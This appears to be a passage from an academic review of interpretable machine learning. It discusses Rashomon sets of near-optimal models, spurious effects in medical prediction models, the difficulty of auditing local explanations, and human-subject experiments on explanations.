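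Near-optimal decision trees can be counted exactly. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) lists the counts for a range of datasets. In one experiment, there was one such tree for the Bank dataset, 7 for Shopping, 140,517 for Electricity and more than 3.5 million for Jannis. The counts depend on the tolerance used to define "near-optimal". A rule from the only near-optimal tree deserves much more confidence than a rule from one of millions.

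Nobody can read millions of trees, so Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, tested whether a few are enough. They used 29 datasets, 20 resamples of each, and trees with up to four levels of tests. They measured a feature's importance by how much the loss of the best trees rose when the trees could not use that feature. Then they compared the results from the best tree and the best 100 trees with those from the best 10,000:

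| Trees used | Datasets with similar top five features | Datasets with a similar full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best tree | 19 of 29 | 5 of 29 |
| Best 100 trees | 26 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

Two top-five lists count as "similar" if their Jaccard index is at least 0.8. Lists that differ in one feature score 0.67, so only lists with the same five features qualify. Full rankings count as similar if their Kendall correlation is at least 0.7, which requires about 85% of all pairs of features to be in the same order. By these measures, the best tree alone was a fair guide to the main features but a poor guide to their order. The comparisons were made within each resample, so they do not show how much the rankings changed from one resample to the next.

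Arslan and colleagues' method requires yes-or-no features, so someone must first turn a measurement such as tumour size into a few tests. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) found that a coarse choice of tests can miss important features and many good trees. Its algorithm considers every possible threshold but can rule out many at once. A tree's score is one point for each misclassified example plus a penalty for each leaf. Moving a threshold past s examples can change the best achievable score by at most s. If the best tree with a split at one threshold scores 85 and the highest score allowed is 75, the algorithm can skip every threshold fewer than ten examples away.

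For models with no readable formula, *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) compares partial dependence curves across the near-optimal models that a search has found. If the curves rise in some models and fall in others, the data do not establish the direction of the effect.

### Reading effects as facts about the world

An effect that appears in every near-optimal model comes from the data and the family of models, not from one particular training run. It can still be wrong about the disease. Chang and colleagues trained additive models to predict deaths in intensive care, and several showed a sudden drop in risk where a measure of blood oxygen equalled 332. Doctors often skip this measurement for healthier patients, and the missing values had been filled in with the average, 332. The drop therefore reflected the lower risk of patients who hadn't been measured, not an effect of oxygen.

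*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a similar mistake in a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death. The model gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. More data from the same hospitals would only have reinforced this pattern. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive.

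The choice of features also changes the effects an analysis finds. In Lipton's example, the coefficient for flu vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of vulnerability such as old age. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, two features were nearly interchangeable, but the outcome depended directly on only one. The model trained without that feature showed no effect for it, even though changing it would have changed the outcome.

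Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several good models instead of one. This helps an expert who knows how the features influence each other, but agreement between the models does not rule out a cause that nobody recorded. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) therefore studies feature importance when both the choice of model and the unrecorded causes are uncertain. A doctor needs an experiment or defensible assumptions about causes to claim that shrinking a tumour would lower a patient's risk, even if the exponent is stable.

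### Auditing explanations without the model

A bank may give a rejected applicant an explanation but keep its model secret. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask when an outsider, or a group of applicants who pool their records, can check such explanations. They define an explanation of an input x as a region around x and a simple rule that should reproduce the classifier inside that region. A sufficient reason fits this definition. Its region is the set of all inputs that share x's values for the chosen features, and its rule always predicts the same class.

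The auditor receives n randomly drawn inputs with their predictions and explanations, and cannot choose further inputs. An explanation's local loss is the share of inputs in its region for which the rule gives the wrong class. The auditor must estimate how many explanations have a local loss above a chosen limit γ. The auditor can test a rule only on the drawn inputs that fall inside its region, so the result depends on λ, the smallest share of all inputs that any region contains.

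The main theorem covers every auditing method and nearly every distribution with a continuous feature. For some classifier and set of explanations, the method fails with a probability of at least one third unless n exceeds a constant times

1 / (ε · λ^(1 − cε))

where ε is the error the auditor will accept and c is a constant. For small ε this grows almost like 1/λ, so regions one tenth the size require nearly ten times as many records. The proof constructs classifiers that nobody can tell apart from fewer than about 1/ε records in a region. The exponent is slightly below 1 because a few regions collect several records by chance while most are still empty.

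The bound is close to the best possible. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a method that checks the explanations in one part of the records against the predictions in the rest. It needs roughly 1/ε² + 1/(λγ²ε²) records.

The share of inputs that a region covers shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. If features are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, a box that covers half of each range contains about one input in a thousand with ten features and one in a million with 20. Linear explanations can cover even fewer inputs. In an example with three nested spheres, any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either has a local loss of at least one sixth or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the inputs, where d is the number of features. For 20 features, that is less than one input in a billion.

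Publishing the formula changes this, because a formula is a rule whose region is the whole input space. λ is therefore 1, and every record tests the same claim. If 3,000 random decisions all match the formula, an auditor can be 95% confident that it differs from the deployed model on at most about one decision in a thousand. A single mismatch can also reveal an error, as the session with a probability of 0.450 did for the printed shopping formula.

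With the formula, a patient can also check an explanation without anyone else's records. Suppose the hospital tells the size-driven patient that tumour size and irregularity guarantee the diagnosis. Pooled records would be useless if no other patient had exactly the same two values. But because the model is monotone, the patient need only calculate the margin at the lowest possible biomarker level.

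Letting an auditor submit chosen inputs is an intermediate level of access. The auditor can then create test cases inside a region, and one exception refutes a claimed guarantee. But if the features are continuous, no finite number of tests proves the guarantee unless the auditor already knows something about the model, such as that it is monotone. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave for later work the question of which kinds of access would be enough. Their theorems also do not cover Shapley values, which come with neither a region nor a rule.

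Passing an audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient. A lender could search its near-optimal models for one that relies on postcodes instead of race, then publish that model's full formula. Every explanation would match the model, but applicants could still face racial discrimination.

### Experiments with people

Experimenters can test whether people can predict a model's output, notice its errors or make better decisions with its help. Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at another. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which studies explanations for a bird classifier, measures simulatability as the share of trials in which the participant chooses the class the model predicted. If the model misclassifies a bird and the participant identifies it correctly, the trial counts as a failure.

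*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports the most relevant experiments for formulas. About 3,800 participants in total estimated apartment prices with help from linear models that used two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely when it was good. Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model's large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

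Results for additive attributions are mixed at best. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) reports two experiments in which people judged whether a model's alerts were correct, with and without SHAP values. The SHAP values affected how participants reasoned, but the results suggested that these values may not be very useful on their own. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025) cites two meta-studies, from 2022 and 2024, which concluded that improvements in task performance could not be attributed to the explanations. A prediction can help by itself, so an experiment has to compare people who see both a prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction.

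Rosenberger and colleagues also tested whether different people need different models. They trained 92 additive models of bicycle hire with comparable accuracy, varying the features, the interactions, the detail of the curves and whether some curves had to be monotone. In an experiment with 108 people, an algorithm learned which model suited each member of one group, while a control group got no personalisation. Members of the first group ended up with different models, but their insights were not significantly better or worse than the control group's. An experiment of this size could have missed a small benefit. Both groups reported strong understanding.

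There is some evidence that explanations help. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compares having no explanation with having one as rules, pictures or plain language, in a task where people worked with an optimisation algorithm. As the title indicates, having an explanation made a difference but its format did not. This may not hold for classifiers, since judging a diagnosis is a different task from optimisation. If it does, whether people see a rule or a plot may matter less than whether the explanation contains the information they need.

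Experiments on logical explanations are rare. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) reports one of the closest, in which participants learned to classify imaginary cacti from explanations produced by a logic program. One group saw full explanations, and three others saw versions that merged details, removed them or did both. Everyone then classified six new cacti without help. A strength of this design is that it tests what people learned rather than what they liked. However, every group saw logical explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether these work better than attributions or no explanation at all. It also does not test whether people understand that a sufficient reason guarantees the prediction.

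Amgoud and Cooper argue from cognitive science that people prefer short explanations, so compact statements of what a decision depended on suit them better than lists of specific changes. Only an experiment with people can confirm this. Two existing designs would work well. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes a study in which people develop a strategy from ten solved cases with attributions and then apply it to 30 new ones. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people choose when to claim a pension, with either useful explanations or ones that add no information, and the experimenters compare each choice with the best one.

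An empty explanation is a useful control because people may be satisfied with an explanation that teaches them nothing, and ratings alone cannot reveal this. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), for example, participants rate explanations built from informative features against explanations built from informative features that are also meant to be understandable. The ratings can show which kind people prefer, but not which leads to fewer mistakes.

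### Whether a simple formula is interpretable in itself

In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) makes perhaps the best case that some models are interpretable because of their form. On this view, people understand a function to the extent that they can grasp it, for instance by working out how a change in the input alters the output, or by predicting its behaviour without calculating. One easily stated reason a linear model makes this possible is that a given change in the input has the same effect everywhere.

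People can teach such facts and check whether others have learned them, so interpretability is more than a feeling of understanding. A poor result in an experiment might therefore show only that the participants lacked training, which most people would also need to read an electrocardiogram. Räz accepts that interpretability comes in degrees and declines as the number of features grows. He also agrees with Lipton that weights depend heavily on the choice of features, but argues that this affects what we can learn about the world from a model, not whether we understand the model.

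Cynthia Rudin argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that noisy data allow many models to be about equally good, and that a large enough set of good models is likely to include simple ones. People would then often not have to give up accuracy to get a readable formula. The argument assumes that simple models can approximate the complex ones well. The readable formula should also be treated with caution, because the same noise makes it only one of many models that are about equally good.

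The opposing view, that interpretability should be tested in experiments with people, starts from Lipton's complaint that researchers declare their models interpretable "axiomatically". Its best argument is that grasping a function is an ability people have or lack. Räz's own criteria, such as anticipating what a model will do, describe human performance, which has to be measured by experiment. The apartment study shows why such experiments matter, since seeing the model's weights helped participants with one task and hurt their performance on another.

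Even experts can misread short formulas, as Lumadjeng and colleagues did when they called the effect of a log-transformed account balance superlinear. The error was found because the formula was public and anyone could redo the calculation, which is an advantage over an opaque model. But if the people who designed a two-term formula can misread it, a hospital should not assume that its doctors will read it correctly.

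Subhash and colleagues take a middle position. They propose choosing formal properties to suit the task and using them as an inexpensive filter before studies with people. A loan applicant needs a list of changes without false entries, because acting on a false one wastes effort. A scientist looking for new protein interactions may accept some false leads to miss fewer real ones. This seems the most sensible view, because a proof can establish the correct answer to a question about a model, but not whether a particular group of people will reach that answer.

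ECSEL would be easy to test in this way. Researchers could give some doctors the formula, others a plot and others only the predictions, then ask how the label would change if a tumour grew by half. Property G2 gives the new scores exactly, so researchers could mark every answer right or wrong.
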